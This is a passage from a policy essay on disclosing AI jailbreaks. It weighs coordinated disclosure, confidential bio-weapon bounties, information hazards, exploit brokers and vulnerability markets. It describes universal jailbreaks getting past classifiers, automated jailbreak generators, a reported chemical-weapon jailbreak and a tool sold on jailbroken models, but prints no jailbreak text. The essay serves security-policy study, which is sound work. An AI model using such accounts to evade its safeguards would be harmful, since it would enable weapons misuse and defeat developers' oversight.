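| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside the product; its vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks |
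| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address; its bounty programme excludes jailbreaks |
| Meta | None described; it excludes jailbreaks from vulnerability reports |

Anthropic's cyber programme comes closest to coordinated disclosure in software security. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. Anthropic set up the programme after the US government intervened over Fable 5, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this outside pressure explains why it handles cyber jailbreaks more openly than weapons-related ones. If they are right, other developers may not open similar programmes until they come under similar pressure.

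A reporting address is not enough by itself. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak and received only an automatic reply. The email included screenshots with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. One unanswered email isn't enough to judge how a company treats reports in general, but this one concerned the kind of danger that such an address exists for. Google's feedback buttons let users flag an answer but give them nowhere to explain the method that produced it.

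Established testers do only slightly better. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release. The developers listen to its reports, but they dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetables for changes and don't guarantee they will act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is partly responsible, because a written record of a known risk could later help prove negligence. A clearinghouse would create such a record whether or not the developer replied.

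As of early December 2026, there appear to be no news reports of another major developer opening a channel for reporting jailbreaks since August. A developer could have changed its policy page without announcing it.

### Many developers, and many chances to leak

When a jailbreak works on many models, the finder has to trust every company that receives the warning to keep it secret. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* shows how quickly the risk of a leak grows with the number of parties told. If n parties each have an independent probability p of leaking, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 1,000, that is about 1% for 10 parties, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about flaws in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software. On the same assumption, a leak from a group that size would be about 81% likely.

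Fewer than ten developers may need to be told about a jailbreak of hosted models, which reduces the risk of a leak. If each of eight developers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking, the chance that at least one would leak is less than 1%. But CERT/CC chose the 1 in 1,000 figure as an illustration, and a single company may have dozens of people working on a case. If each developer had a 1 in 20 chance of leaking, the overall risk would be about a third.

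An embargo on serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, broke this way in October 2026. *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) describes how the security firm Calif reported the first flaw on 11 August. OpenAI and the firm Wiz later found the problem independently, and each had to keep the secret too. The flaws' catalogue numbers leaked on 20 October, the PHP team brought its release forward by a day, and half an hour later Calif posted a demonstration video by mistake.

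Chainguard, a software distributor, then released the fix more than six hours before the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said attackers were already exploiting the flaws. The PHP Foundation said it had found no working public exploit and called the release a unilateral break of the embargo. Lorenc also said his team had found the same flaws in one night with an advanced AI model, after a researcher mentioned only that a PHP bug was coming. Jailbreakers who announce a technique but withhold the details face the same problem, because the announcement alone can lead others to the technique.

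This case still partly supports coordinated disclosure. The flaw stayed secret for ten weeks, and by the time it leaked, the PHP team had a fix almost ready to release. Similarly, in 2008 a security firm accidentally published the details of a flaw in the internet's address system, but vendors had released their patches 13 days earlier. A leak late in an embargo is much less harmful than publication on the first day. A leak that reaches only attackers may be worse than publication, though, because developers won't know they need to hurry.

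The problem that Chainguard caused also doesn't arise with jailbreaks of hosted models. Fixing a hosted model gives attackers no patch to study, so each company can protect its model without waiting for slower companies.

If seven developers fix a jailbreak and the eighth never answers, the coordinator can either publish a method that still works on one model or let the least cooperative company delay everyone. CERT/CC tries to discourage vendors from releasing early by warning that it may leave them out of future cases. That threat is hard to carry out with a universal jailbreak, because a developer that isn't told about the jailbreak can't protect the public from its model. A partial solution is to publish only an outline of the jailbreak and name the companies that were notified, as CERT/CC did in 2025, but outsiders then can't test the fixes themselves.

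### Models nobody can recall

Open-weight models are the hardest case for coordinated disclosure. A private warning can help the developer improve its next release, and companies that host the current one can add filters. But neither step changes the copies people already have, so a jailbreak that works on those copies today will still work after it is published.

The same jailbreak may work on both hosted models and models that people can download. DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral, three of the companies CERT/CC notified in 2025, all release downloadable models. Even if every developer fixes its hosted service, publishing the full method would still help people who run older downloaded models jailbreak them.

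It is uncertain how much publishing a jailbreak would help people misuse an open-weight model. Skilled users can often retrain their own copy to stop refusing requests, so a jailbreak may add little for them. It would add more for people who can't retrain a model. Transluce's exception for information hazards lets it withhold the details in such cases, possibly permanently. Even after coordinated disclosure, the finder may therefore keep the most dangerous jailbreaks of open-weight models confidential and tell the public only that a weakness exists.

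## The case for keeping jailbreaks confidential

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to biological weapons, and participants must agree to disclose these jailbreaks only to the company, even after it has fixed them on its hosted models. The argument for these terms is that such jailbreaks stay dangerous after the fix and that hardly anybody needs to read them.

### Information hazards

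The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named the general worry in *Information Hazards*. He defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it.

Three of Bostrom's categories fit jailbreaks. The text of a jailbreak is a data hazard, meaning that the danger lies in specific details, as with the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A description of how the jailbreak works is an idea hazard, because a general idea may be all that a capable person needs to work out the details. The news that somebody has jailbroken a particular model may be an attention hazard. Attackers have far more options than they can investigate, so drawing attention to one, even one that is already public, narrows their search.

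Bostrom catalogued the harms that information can cause but didn't weigh them against the benefits of openness, so the concept of an information hazard isn't enough on its own to justify keeping a jailbreak secret. He also warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the secret is valuable. Anyone arguing for confidentiality therefore has to show that the possible harm is very large and that publication would bring little benefit.

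A published jailbreak could cause very large harm, most obviously by helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons, explosives and planning attacks. Some former members said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Being willing to use such a weapon doesn't mean being able to make one, but the reports suggest that at least one violent group would be interested in a published jailbreak.

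Publishing a jailbreak has less benefit than publishing a software flaw, because users of a hosted model have no patch to install. People who run a program themselves need to know when to install a patch, and the details of the flaw help them check whether they have already been attacked. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* reflects this need. When the company finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to publish the details after 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out. Claude's users gain no protection from learning how a fixed jailbreak worked, so Anthropic is not applying a double standard if it asks for silence about its own models. Other developers and researchers could use the details, and supporters of confidentiality would share them with those groups privately.

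A patched jailbreak may also help attackers find one that works. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The testers developed a universal jailbreak that got past Anthropic's usual detection methods, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weaknesses, not just that technique. The testers also built an automated system that turned a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. An attacker with similar tools might be able to start from a published jailbreak that no longer works.

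This evidence supports secrecy most clearly when a developer has blocked only the reported version of a jailbreak. If the developer has blocked the whole class, the published text gives an attacker much less to build on. Finders outside the company usually can't tell which kind of fix it made, so they have reason to be cautious about publishing the text.

### The private biological bounties

In April 2026, OpenAI opened applications for a bounty on its GPT-5.5 model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biosafety questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. The company invited a vetted list of testers and considered applications from others. The disclosure rule read, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." In July, OpenAI turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme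 that also covers newer models. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and accepted applicants must still sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Anthropic's programme began with *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), which offered invited researchers the chance to test unreleased safety classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it made the programme invitation-only to give testers timely feedback, so the invitations weren't explicitly a secrecy measure. The non-disclosure terms clearly are, since according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave they forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme "without express consent". Unlike an embargo under coordinated disclosure, these terms have no end date.

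A researcher who isn't accepted into a bounty, or won't agree to its terms, can still report some jailbreaks directly to Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that such a researcher has nowhere safe to report a weapons-related jailbreak directly to a developer, but Anthropic has a public form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information related to biological threats. The page that introduces the form mentions no payment and sets no terms about publication. The company also accepts reports of such jailbreaks that people find on social media, and its *Voluntary commitments* gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks in general. Anthropic doesn't promise a reward or a reply to people who report in these ways.

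Anthropic is much more open about jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Its programme for Fable 5 lets finders publish them at an agreed time. The programme's terms resemble the company's rules for ordinary flaws in its own code, which do not cover jailbreaks. Under those rules, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. It also promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations.

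Besides government pressure, there may be another reason to treat cyber jailbreaks more openly than biological ones. Defenders of computer systems can use published research to find and fix weaknesses before an attack, while defences against a new pathogen may take months or years to develop. That difference could justify stricter secrecy for biology, but it doesn't explain why every finding must stay secret permanently.

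### What government testers keep private

AISI and CAISI also report jailbreaks to developers in confidence, but the public learns something about their work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that AISI began testing the company's biological safeguards in May 2025 and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. It describes the kinds of repair that followed, such as engineering changes and extra training for classifiers, but not the jailbreaks themselves.

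Confidentiality helps testers get access that no developer would give to someone who might publish everything. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed, and it turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic let government testers see its classifiers' scores and a record of weaknesses it already knew about. A detailed report based on this access could reveal how the defences work as well as how to defeat them.

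AISI's work with OpenAI also made universal jailbreaks harder to find. By the end, finding one took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation warnings, which would probably have gotten an ordinary user banned. In a separate test, CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on a person's behalf, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Schneier's complaint that vendors ignore private reports doesn't fit this case, although these were mostly software flaws, which are easier to repair than jailbreaks. Government institutes also have more influence over developers than most finders do, so an independent researcher can't expect the same response.

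The public has to rely heavily on the companies for information about what the testers found. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and a short statement from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, both refer readers to the posts by OpenAI and Anthropic. Those posts are informative, but the companies had an interest in presenting the flaws as problems they had dealt with.

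AISI does publish overall results. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. In a talk published in December 2025, Davies said they had jailbroken every system they tested. These results show that safeguards are improving but still fail, without revealing how to defeat them. AISI has sometimes gone further, as in February 2026, when it publicly introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. So even an institute that usually reports in confidence saw some value in making a method public.

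### Objections to permanent silence

Permanent confidentiality can hide a developer's repeated failure to fix a jailbreak. Suppose five people report variations of the same jailbreak over a year, each under a non-disclosure agreement. None knows about the others, and the public doesn't learn that the first four repairs were inadequate. Supporters of confidentiality can reply that developers could publish the figures that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want from a clearinghouse, such as repair times, while keeping the methods secret. That would answer most of the objection, but neither OpenAI in its July 2026 announcement nor Anthropic in its 2025 one promised to publish such figures.

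A jailbreak may also work on a rival company's model, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the non-disclosure terms leave it unclear whether the finder may warn that company. The developer that received the report could warn the rival instead. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed it.

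The agreement shows that competitors can share jailbreaks without making them public. It doesn't help developers outside the Forum, and outsiders can't see how often members use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose more openness about this sharing and freedom for finders to warn other developers themselves. Neither change would make a jailbreak public, so people who favour secrecy because of information hazards have little reason to oppose them.

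Developers also judge the severity of the jailbreaks they receive. After Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. It concluded that the technique hadn't exposed any abilities unique to its most powerful models. Anthropic was judging a flaw in its own product, but it partly addressed this problem by reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. Outsiders could also repeat the comparison with other models if they had the details. Somebody who submits a jailbreak to a private bounty normally gets no such outside review.

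A shared scale could make these judgements more consistent. Anthropic's published draft for cyber jailbreaks scores four things: how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. The total determines a severity level from 0 to 4. Reviewers may raise the level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but may not lower it.

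The scale also gives some support to confidentiality. A public jailbreak gets the full score for how easily attackers can obtain it, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. This is a reasonable measure of current danger but a poor one of how badly the safeguards failed. Two equally powerful jailbreaks could get different ratings only because one finder kept quiet. If a developer published only these ratings, its non-disclosure agreements could make its safeguards look better than they are.

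Fear of lawsuits may also make developers reluctant to record jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favor of a bill that would limit developers' liability for mass harm, then retreated after a public backlash. Supporters of confidentiality can argue that developers will accept more reports if doing so doesn't bring publicity. That may be true, but a non-disclosure agreement generally doesn't stop a court from ordering a company to produce its records. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties that create such records anyway, so fear of liability may do more to explain why other developers accept no reports.

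The terms may also deter the people developers most want to hear from. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially when they might not get paid. OpenAI's rules for GPT-5.5 promised the full reward only to the first person whose jailbreak cleared all five questions. Anyone who found a second one might have received nothing and still had to keep it confidential.

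Comments about the GPT-5.5 bounty on the programmers' forum Hacker News were mostly critical. Commenters objected that the non-disclosure agreement would silence participants, that people whose submissions OpenAI rejected would have no recourse, and that people outside the programme had no responsible way to report. One person with relevant interests wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". These comments don't show how many skilled testers stayed away. OpenAI might reply that it can reasonably ask more of people who test for biological weapons than of people who look for website bugs, because a successful test may produce dangerous information.

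Strict confidentiality terms can cause the disclosure they are meant to prevent if finders reject them and publish on social media instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think many jailbreakers already do this. Developers can't enforce confidentiality on people who never signed an agreement, and monitoring can only limit the damage once a jailbreak is circulating. Anthropic, for example, pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks, which may help it respond sooner.

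### Existence, general nature and usable text

A finder or developer can withhold the usable text of a jailbreak, its general nature, or the fact that it exists. Most arguments about confidentiality treat these as one decision, but the main proposals differ in what they would keep secret:

| Approach | Existence | General nature | Usable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The private biological bounties | Secret unless the company consents | Secret unless the company consents | Secret unless the company consents |
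| Government testers' 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic | Public | Partly public | Secret |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed terms | Public after a fix or a reasonable delay | Public after a fix or a reasonable delay | Secret |
| Full disclosure | Public at once | Public at once | Public at once |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave strongly criticize the current agreements, but they would still let developers keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. Transluce's exception for information hazards would also let Transluce publish a finding without its dangerous details. Much of the dispute over biological jailbreaks is therefore about whether the public may know that a jailbreak existed and roughly how it worked.

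The case for hiding a jailbreak's existence is strongest before the developer fixes it, when even a hint can lead others to it, as Lorenc's account of the PHP flaws suggests. After the fix, attackers learn much less from knowing it existed, particularly since AISI has found jailbreaks in every system it tested. That knowledge remains useful to governments and customers who want to know how well a developer's safeguards work. Disclosure can also embarrass the developer, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the current agreements do more to protect companies' reputations than to protect the public.

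Deciding how much to reveal about a jailbreak's general nature is harder. A short description may let a skilled attacker reconstruct the method, as Bostrom's idea hazard suggests, but other developers may need the same description to check their own models. Anthropic accepted some of this risk in September 2025, when it publicly described five kinds of weakness that government testers had found in its classifiers. At the time, it was still using one of the universal jailbreaks to improve its safeguards. Participants in its private bounty need the company's permission to publish a similar summary, even after the weakness is fixed. Anthropic evidently thinks some such descriptions are safe to release, so its disagreement with critics is partly about who should decide which ones to publish.

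## The case for selling jailbreaks

Many people who report jailbreaks get nothing for their work, often from companies that could easily pay them. Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks offers no money, and the paid biological bounties are open only to accepted applicants. Software researchers had a similar complaint in the 2000s, and some decided to sell what they found.

### Payment for skilled work

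In March 2009 three well-known researchers, Charlie Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov, launched a campaign called "No More Free Bugs" at the CanSecWest security conference. Threatpost's *No more free bugs for software vendors* reports that researchers spent days or weeks looking for flaws and gave most of their reports to vendors for free. The three said they would stop doing so in most cases.

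Miller had just used a flaw in Apple's Safari browser at the conference and had not reported it to Apple. SensePost's *Like deja-vu (all over again)* quotes Miller as saying that Apple employs people to find such flaws, so it knows the work is worth paying for. "Vulnerabilities have a market value", Miller said, and it made no sense to give one away.

Miller also thought the public would benefit, telling a security mailing list that rewards would lead more researchers to look for flaws and report them (Miller, 2009). In another message, Miller (2009) suggested that the big vendors pay into a shared fund for independent finders, perhaps held at CERT. So Miller, the campaign's best-known advocate, would have preferred vendors to pay, with sales to anyone else as a second choice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI developers to pay for jailbreaks in much the same way.

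A researcher at the security company Sophos called Miller "breathtakingly cavalier" about the safety of other people's data. Another security researcher, Joanna Rutkowska (2009), saw no reason for vendors to start paying, or even to care, if researchers withheld their reports. Her objection is stronger for jailbreaks, because most of the people a jailbreak endangers are not the developer's customers.

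Vendors may also lose the bidding. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher, argued in a conference talk that Google and Microsoft would never be able to outbid the US government. If Soghoian (2012) was right, a finder who insists on the market price will often sell to a buyer who wants the flaw to stay open.

### Prices as a measure of security

Supporters of open markets also argue that the public can use prices to judge how secure a product is. Suppose a developer publicly offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak and nobody claims the money. Either finding one takes more than $50,000 worth of effort, or the people who could do it have better offers or don't like the terms. If the developer raises the offer to $1 million and still nobody claims it, customers have a much better reason to trust the model than its marketing.

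In his 2005 talk *Vulnerability markets*, Rainer Böhme, who studies the economics of security, described the existing market as "neither structured nor liquid", meaning that it had few common rules and that buyers and sellers could not trade easily. *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) lists the five types of market that Böhme distinguished: bug challenges, bug auctions, vulnerability brokers, exploit derivatives and cyber-insurance.

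Exploit derivatives are contracts that pay a fixed sum if a particular security failure happens. For example, a contract might pay $100 if somebody publicly demonstrates a universal jailbreak of a certain model before the end of the year. If the contract trades at $30, traders think the chance is roughly 30%. Anyone could see the price, and traders could set it without anyone having to reveal a jailbreak.

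This market would also reward publication. Miller pointed out that a researcher who had found a flaw could buy a lot of contracts, release the flaw and collect the money. Miller was looking for ways to pay researchers, so this counted in the idea's favour. But for a jailbreak related to biological weapons, the market would be paying the finder for full disclosure. Miller also doubted that enough people would trade, and thought that others would copy the trades of well-known researchers and drive up the price.

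The public can learn much less from the prices brokers pay. On the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, Mark Dowd, who co-founded a company that sold exploits to governments, explained that vulnerabilities aren't interchangeable the way burgers are. The price a customer will pay depends on its mission and the details of the exploit. A low price for a jailbreak could therefore mean that the model is easy to jailbreak, or only that few customers want to jailbreak it.

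### How an exploit broker works

An exploit is a working method for taking advantage of a vulnerability. Miller tried to sell two before brokers were common, and his results show why finders use brokers.

Miller, who had spent five years at the US National Security Agency, found a flaw in a common Linux program in 2005. After a long dispute with the agency over whether the flaw was classified, Miller offered it to government buyers through a friend's company, which took 10%. One organisation offered $10,000. Another agreed to $80,000 so quickly that Miller suspected the price was too low. That buyer would pay only if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux. Miller handed over the exploit for testing and waited more than two weeks. Because the buyer already had the exploit but had not paid, Miller accepted $50,000 without the condition.

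Miller's second sale failed. In January 2007 an acquaintance asked him for help selling a flaw in Microsoft's PowerPoint. Miller guessed that a government might pay $50,000 for it, or a company $20,000. He received offers as low as $5,000 and agreed to $12,000, but Microsoft patched the flaw before the sale went through, 24 days after the acquaintance had found it.

A broker already knows the buyers and can test an exploit quickly, so the finder doesn't have to call strangers while the exploit loses value. In return, the broker usually wants exclusive rights. Miller notes that these bring the highest prices but that a buyer can't really enforce them, because the finder still knows the flaw after selling it. If the finder secretly sells it again, the first buyer may never be able to prove it.

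Payment in stages partly solves this problem, because a seller who is still owed money has a reason to keep quiet and keep the exploit working. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* describes contracts between Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg, and Peter Williams, an executive at a US defence contractor. Operation Zero agreed to pay $240,000 for the first exploit, and more once it had confirmed that the exploit worked. Williams would also earn money for updates, such as a version that got around a patch from the software's maker. For the last exploit, Operation Zero promised $300,000 in the first month and $100,000 in each of two later months.

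According to SecurityWeek, brokers like Operation Zero then typically resell the exploit to government agencies or private organisations without telling the vendor. If the vendor knew, it would patch the flaw and make the exploit worthless.

Brokers used to keep their prices private. Fortune (2016) reports that this changed in 2015, when a broker called Zerodium publicly offered $1 million for a way to hack iPhones. Other brokers have since advertised much larger sums. The figures below come from SecurityWeek, Zero Day, SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* and SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*. They are all offers, not sales:

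| Broker | Target | Advertised offer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Zero | Some mobile phone exploits | $200,000 to $20 million |
| Crowdfense | Phones, by text message, with no action from the victim | Up to $9 million |
| Crowdfense | iPhones | $5 million to $7 million |
| Crowdfense | Android phones | Up to $5 million |
| Crowdfense | iMessage and WhatsApp | $3 million to $5 million |
| Crowdfense | Safari browser | Up to $3.5 million |
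| Crowdfense | Chrome browser | Up to $3 million |
| Zerodium | Highest public offer when Operation Zero announced its $20 million | Up to $2.5 million |

These lists are partly advertising. Operation Zero's chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, thought Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their public lists suggested. Sellers may also get much less than the top figure. The largest Williams contract that Zero Day describes was for $2 million, a tenth of Operation Zero's highest offer. The comparison is rough because prosecutors haven't revealed what kind of software the exploit targeted.

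### The eight exploits sold to Operation Zero

Williams stole the exploits he sold from his employer, Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the US government and its allies. He pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets in October 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, he took at least eight exploit components from the company's secure network over three years and sold them to a broker for cryptocurrency. The US attorney on the case called such brokers "the next wave of international arms dealers".

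On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts his employer's loss at $35 million. Operation Zero had promised him more than $4 million for all eight exploits, but he had collected only about $1.3 million when the FBI confronted him. Zero Day reports that a court later ordered him to pay his former employers $10 million in restitution.

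On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, Zelenyuk and five associated people and companies. The Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale* alleges that Operation Zero resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. The company had advertised that it would sell only to non-NATO customers. One of the people sanctioned had previously worked with Operation Zero and was a suspected member of Trickbot, a gang that has attacked hospitals with ransomware. The Treasury also sanctioned Advance Security Solutions, a broker founded in 2025 that operates in the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan and likewise offered bounties for exploits of US-built software. Americans who sell to either company now risk civil or criminal penalties.

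Supporters of selling can reasonably reply that Williams stole what he sold, so his case is weak evidence about finders who sell their own work. The resale of his code is more relevant to them. Williams learned that another broker, in South Korea, was selling some of the code he had sold to Operation Zero, and he kept selling. His lawyer told the court that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that the Russian government would get the tools. If that is true, an honest seller would know just as little about where an exploit ended up.

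Selling to a company that serves allied governments helps, but Trenchant was such a company and still lost control of its tools. Coruna, an iPhone hacking kit, may be another example. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report in which two former L3Harris employees said Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit. The post also quotes a security expert who said foreign adversaries and criminal groups were using it. Any link between Coruna and Williams's sales is speculation.

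### The IRIS C2 affair

A finder may also sell to someone who isn't a genuine broker. IRIS C2, a company that says it is based in McLean, Virginia, advertised payments of $10,000 to $7 million for zero-days and partly finished exploits. In July 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) revealed that the people behind it were Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, who have felony convictions and a history of setting up fake intelligence companies to smear public figures.

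Wohl said IRIS C2 had about 40 employees, none of whom could list the job on LinkedIn. He repeatedly mentioned work on federal contracts but wouldn't give details. The company behind IRIS C2 had registered as a federal contractor, but Krebs on Security found no sign that it was working on any direct government contracts. Wohl, who has no formal training in computer science or security, also said researchers regularly brought the company unfinished findings, which it then made reliable. Krebs on Security did not document a completed purchase, so it is unclear whether anyone received the advertised payments.

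Miller had described this danger in 2007. Sellers are in a hurry because their exploit could lose its value at any time, and they may have to approach buyers they know nothing about. A fake broker is also hard to recognise, since a real one would be just as unwilling to discuss its staff and customers. A finder who sent IRIS C2 an exploit for evaluation would have had to trust Wohl and Burkman with it before being paid.

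### Buyers who tell the vendor

Someone who finds a flaw can sell it without keeping it from the vendor. The Zero Day Initiative, which the network security company TippingPoint ran when Miller wrote about it, buys vulnerabilities and reports them to the companies that can fix them. It had 532 registered researchers and bought 82 vulnerabilities in 2006, disclosing 57 that year. Microsoft patched at least 17 flaws in 2006 that came from this programme or a similar one run by the security company iDefense.

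Security companies that buy flaws offer a relatively safe and quick way to get paid, but they pay far less than a government might. Miller quotes an estimate of $2,000 to $10,000 for each purchase, compared with up to $250,000 for some exploits that governments bought. A security company can afford to buy flaws because its main business is protecting customers, and buying a flaw lets it start protecting them before the vendor releases a patch.

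0DIN, the Mozilla programme that claimed 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5, applies a version of this model to AI. It pays people for jailbreaks and sells customers access to reports before they are public. For a finder who wants money but doesn't want to help attackers, selling to 0DIN is probably the best existing alternative to a developer's own bounty.

Early access weakens the embargo, though. Ordinary coordinated disclosure gives early notice of a flaw to people who can help fix it, while 0DIN's model can also give it to people who have paid. For illustration, if 50 customers each had a 1 in 100 chance of leaking a report, the CERT Coordination Center's formula would put the chance of at least one leak at about 40%. The danger depends on what customers receive, since a filter that detects a jailbreak is much safer to share than the jailbreak's text.

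Early access to a jailbreak also helps less than early access to a flaw in ordinary software, because a customer can block the jailbreak only in its own product. Blocking it there gives the customer some protection from embarrassment or misuse of its service, but until the developer acts, it does very little to protect the people a weapon or cyberattack might harm.

A firm that sells early access also has a financial reason to delay publication, since the access is worth nothing once everyone can read the report. It could address this conflict by telling the developer immediately, and no later than its customers, and by setting a publication date that neither it nor its customers can extend. It should also warn other affected developers, whether or not they subscribe.

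### Whether brokers buy universal jailbreaks

As of early December 2026, no exploit broker appears to publicly list a price for universal jailbreaks, and no sale of one to a broker appears to be documented. Brokers advertise prices for exploits for phones, browsers, messaging apps and similar software.

The Treasury's announcement about Operation Zero comes closest. It says that Zelenyuk and the company tried to develop ways to extract personal and other sensitive data that people upload to AI applications. That would be an ordinary kind of spying on an AI system's users, and it is not evidence that Operation Zero wanted to get past a model's safeguards.

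Private sales may still happen. Brokers kept even their software prices secret for years, and the public learned the details of Williams's contracts only because he was stealing from his employer. But brokers that want to attract finders now advertise widely and have had several years to add jailbreaks to their lists. None appears to have done so, which suggests that demand is weak or that jailbreaks are hard to trade.

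### Why a jailbreak may be hard to sell

Buyers want to know that a jailbreak works before they pay for it, but once they have seen the text, they can use it without paying. Miller describes the same problem with exploits and proposes that the buyer and seller meet in person. The buyer installs the software on the seller's computer, and the seller attacks it over a direct cable and then takes the computer home, so that the buyer can't record the attack.

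The seller of a jailbreak could try something similar by putting the buyer's questions to the model and returning only the answers. But the buyer would have trouble telling whether the answers came from the advertised model. The test would also run on the developer's servers, where monitoring might detect it. Even a vague description of the jailbreak could give the idea away, as Miller warned about software flaws.

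A developer can also destroy a jailbreak's value quickly, since a fix to a hosted model reaches every user at once. Suppose a jailbreak is worth *v* dollars a day to a buyer, and the developer has the same chance *q* of blocking it each day. Its expected value is then about *v*/*q*. At $1,000 a day, the jailbreak would be worth about $100,000 if the daily chance were 1%, but only about $10,000 if it were 10%. Using the jailbreak makes detection more likely, so it may stop working sooner for the buyers who would get the most from it.

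Payment in stages could reduce this risk, as it does for software. A buyer could pay monthly while the jailbreak still worked, or pay the seller for a new version whenever the developer blocked the old one. Some jailbreaks may also last much longer than a day, as Inception reportedly did on Claude, and one that the developer can't fix for that long could be worth a lot.

Open-weight models further limit the price of a jailbreak, because a buyer can retrain one to stop refusing requests without having to hide from the developer or worry about a patch. A jailbreak of a hosted model is worth buying only if that model can do something useful that the open-weight one can't, and the buyer can't find a jailbreak on their own. A government whose own testers can find jailbreaks within hours might see little reason to pay millions for one.

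People with less skill have more reason to pay, but they may not want the jailbreak itself. The hacker Trim, for example, sells a tool built on jailbroken Claude models. Customers can judge the tool by its results, so Trim can prove that the jailbreak works without revealing it, and can keep selling the tool to new customers until Anthropic blocks the jailbreak. If criminals pay for universal jailbreaks, they may be paying for services like this one, which wouldn't appear on a broker's price list.

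## The case for government stockpiles, and the reviews meant to limit them

Governments that find or buy software flaws don't always tell the vendor. Officials have defended keeping some flaws for the state's own use, and the United States and Britain have published the rules they follow. No government appears to have said it keeps universal jailbreaks for its own use, so applying this reasoning to jailbreaks is hypothetical.

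### Why governments keep some vulnerabilities

An intelligence agency can use an unpatched flaw to read a foreign ministry's messages or identify the hackers who broke into a hospital. Police can use one to get into a suspect's phone, and armed forces can use one to disable an enemy's equipment without bombing it.

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, had run the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes Joyce on the need to act against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, argued the same year that disclosing every vulnerability would amount to unilateral disarmament, because rival states wouldn't disclose theirs.

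How one-sided this would be depends on whether a rival has already found the same flaw. If one has, both sides lose a tool when the flaw is disclosed. If nobody else has found it, only the discloser loses a tool, though the fix still protects people from anyone who would have found the flaw later.

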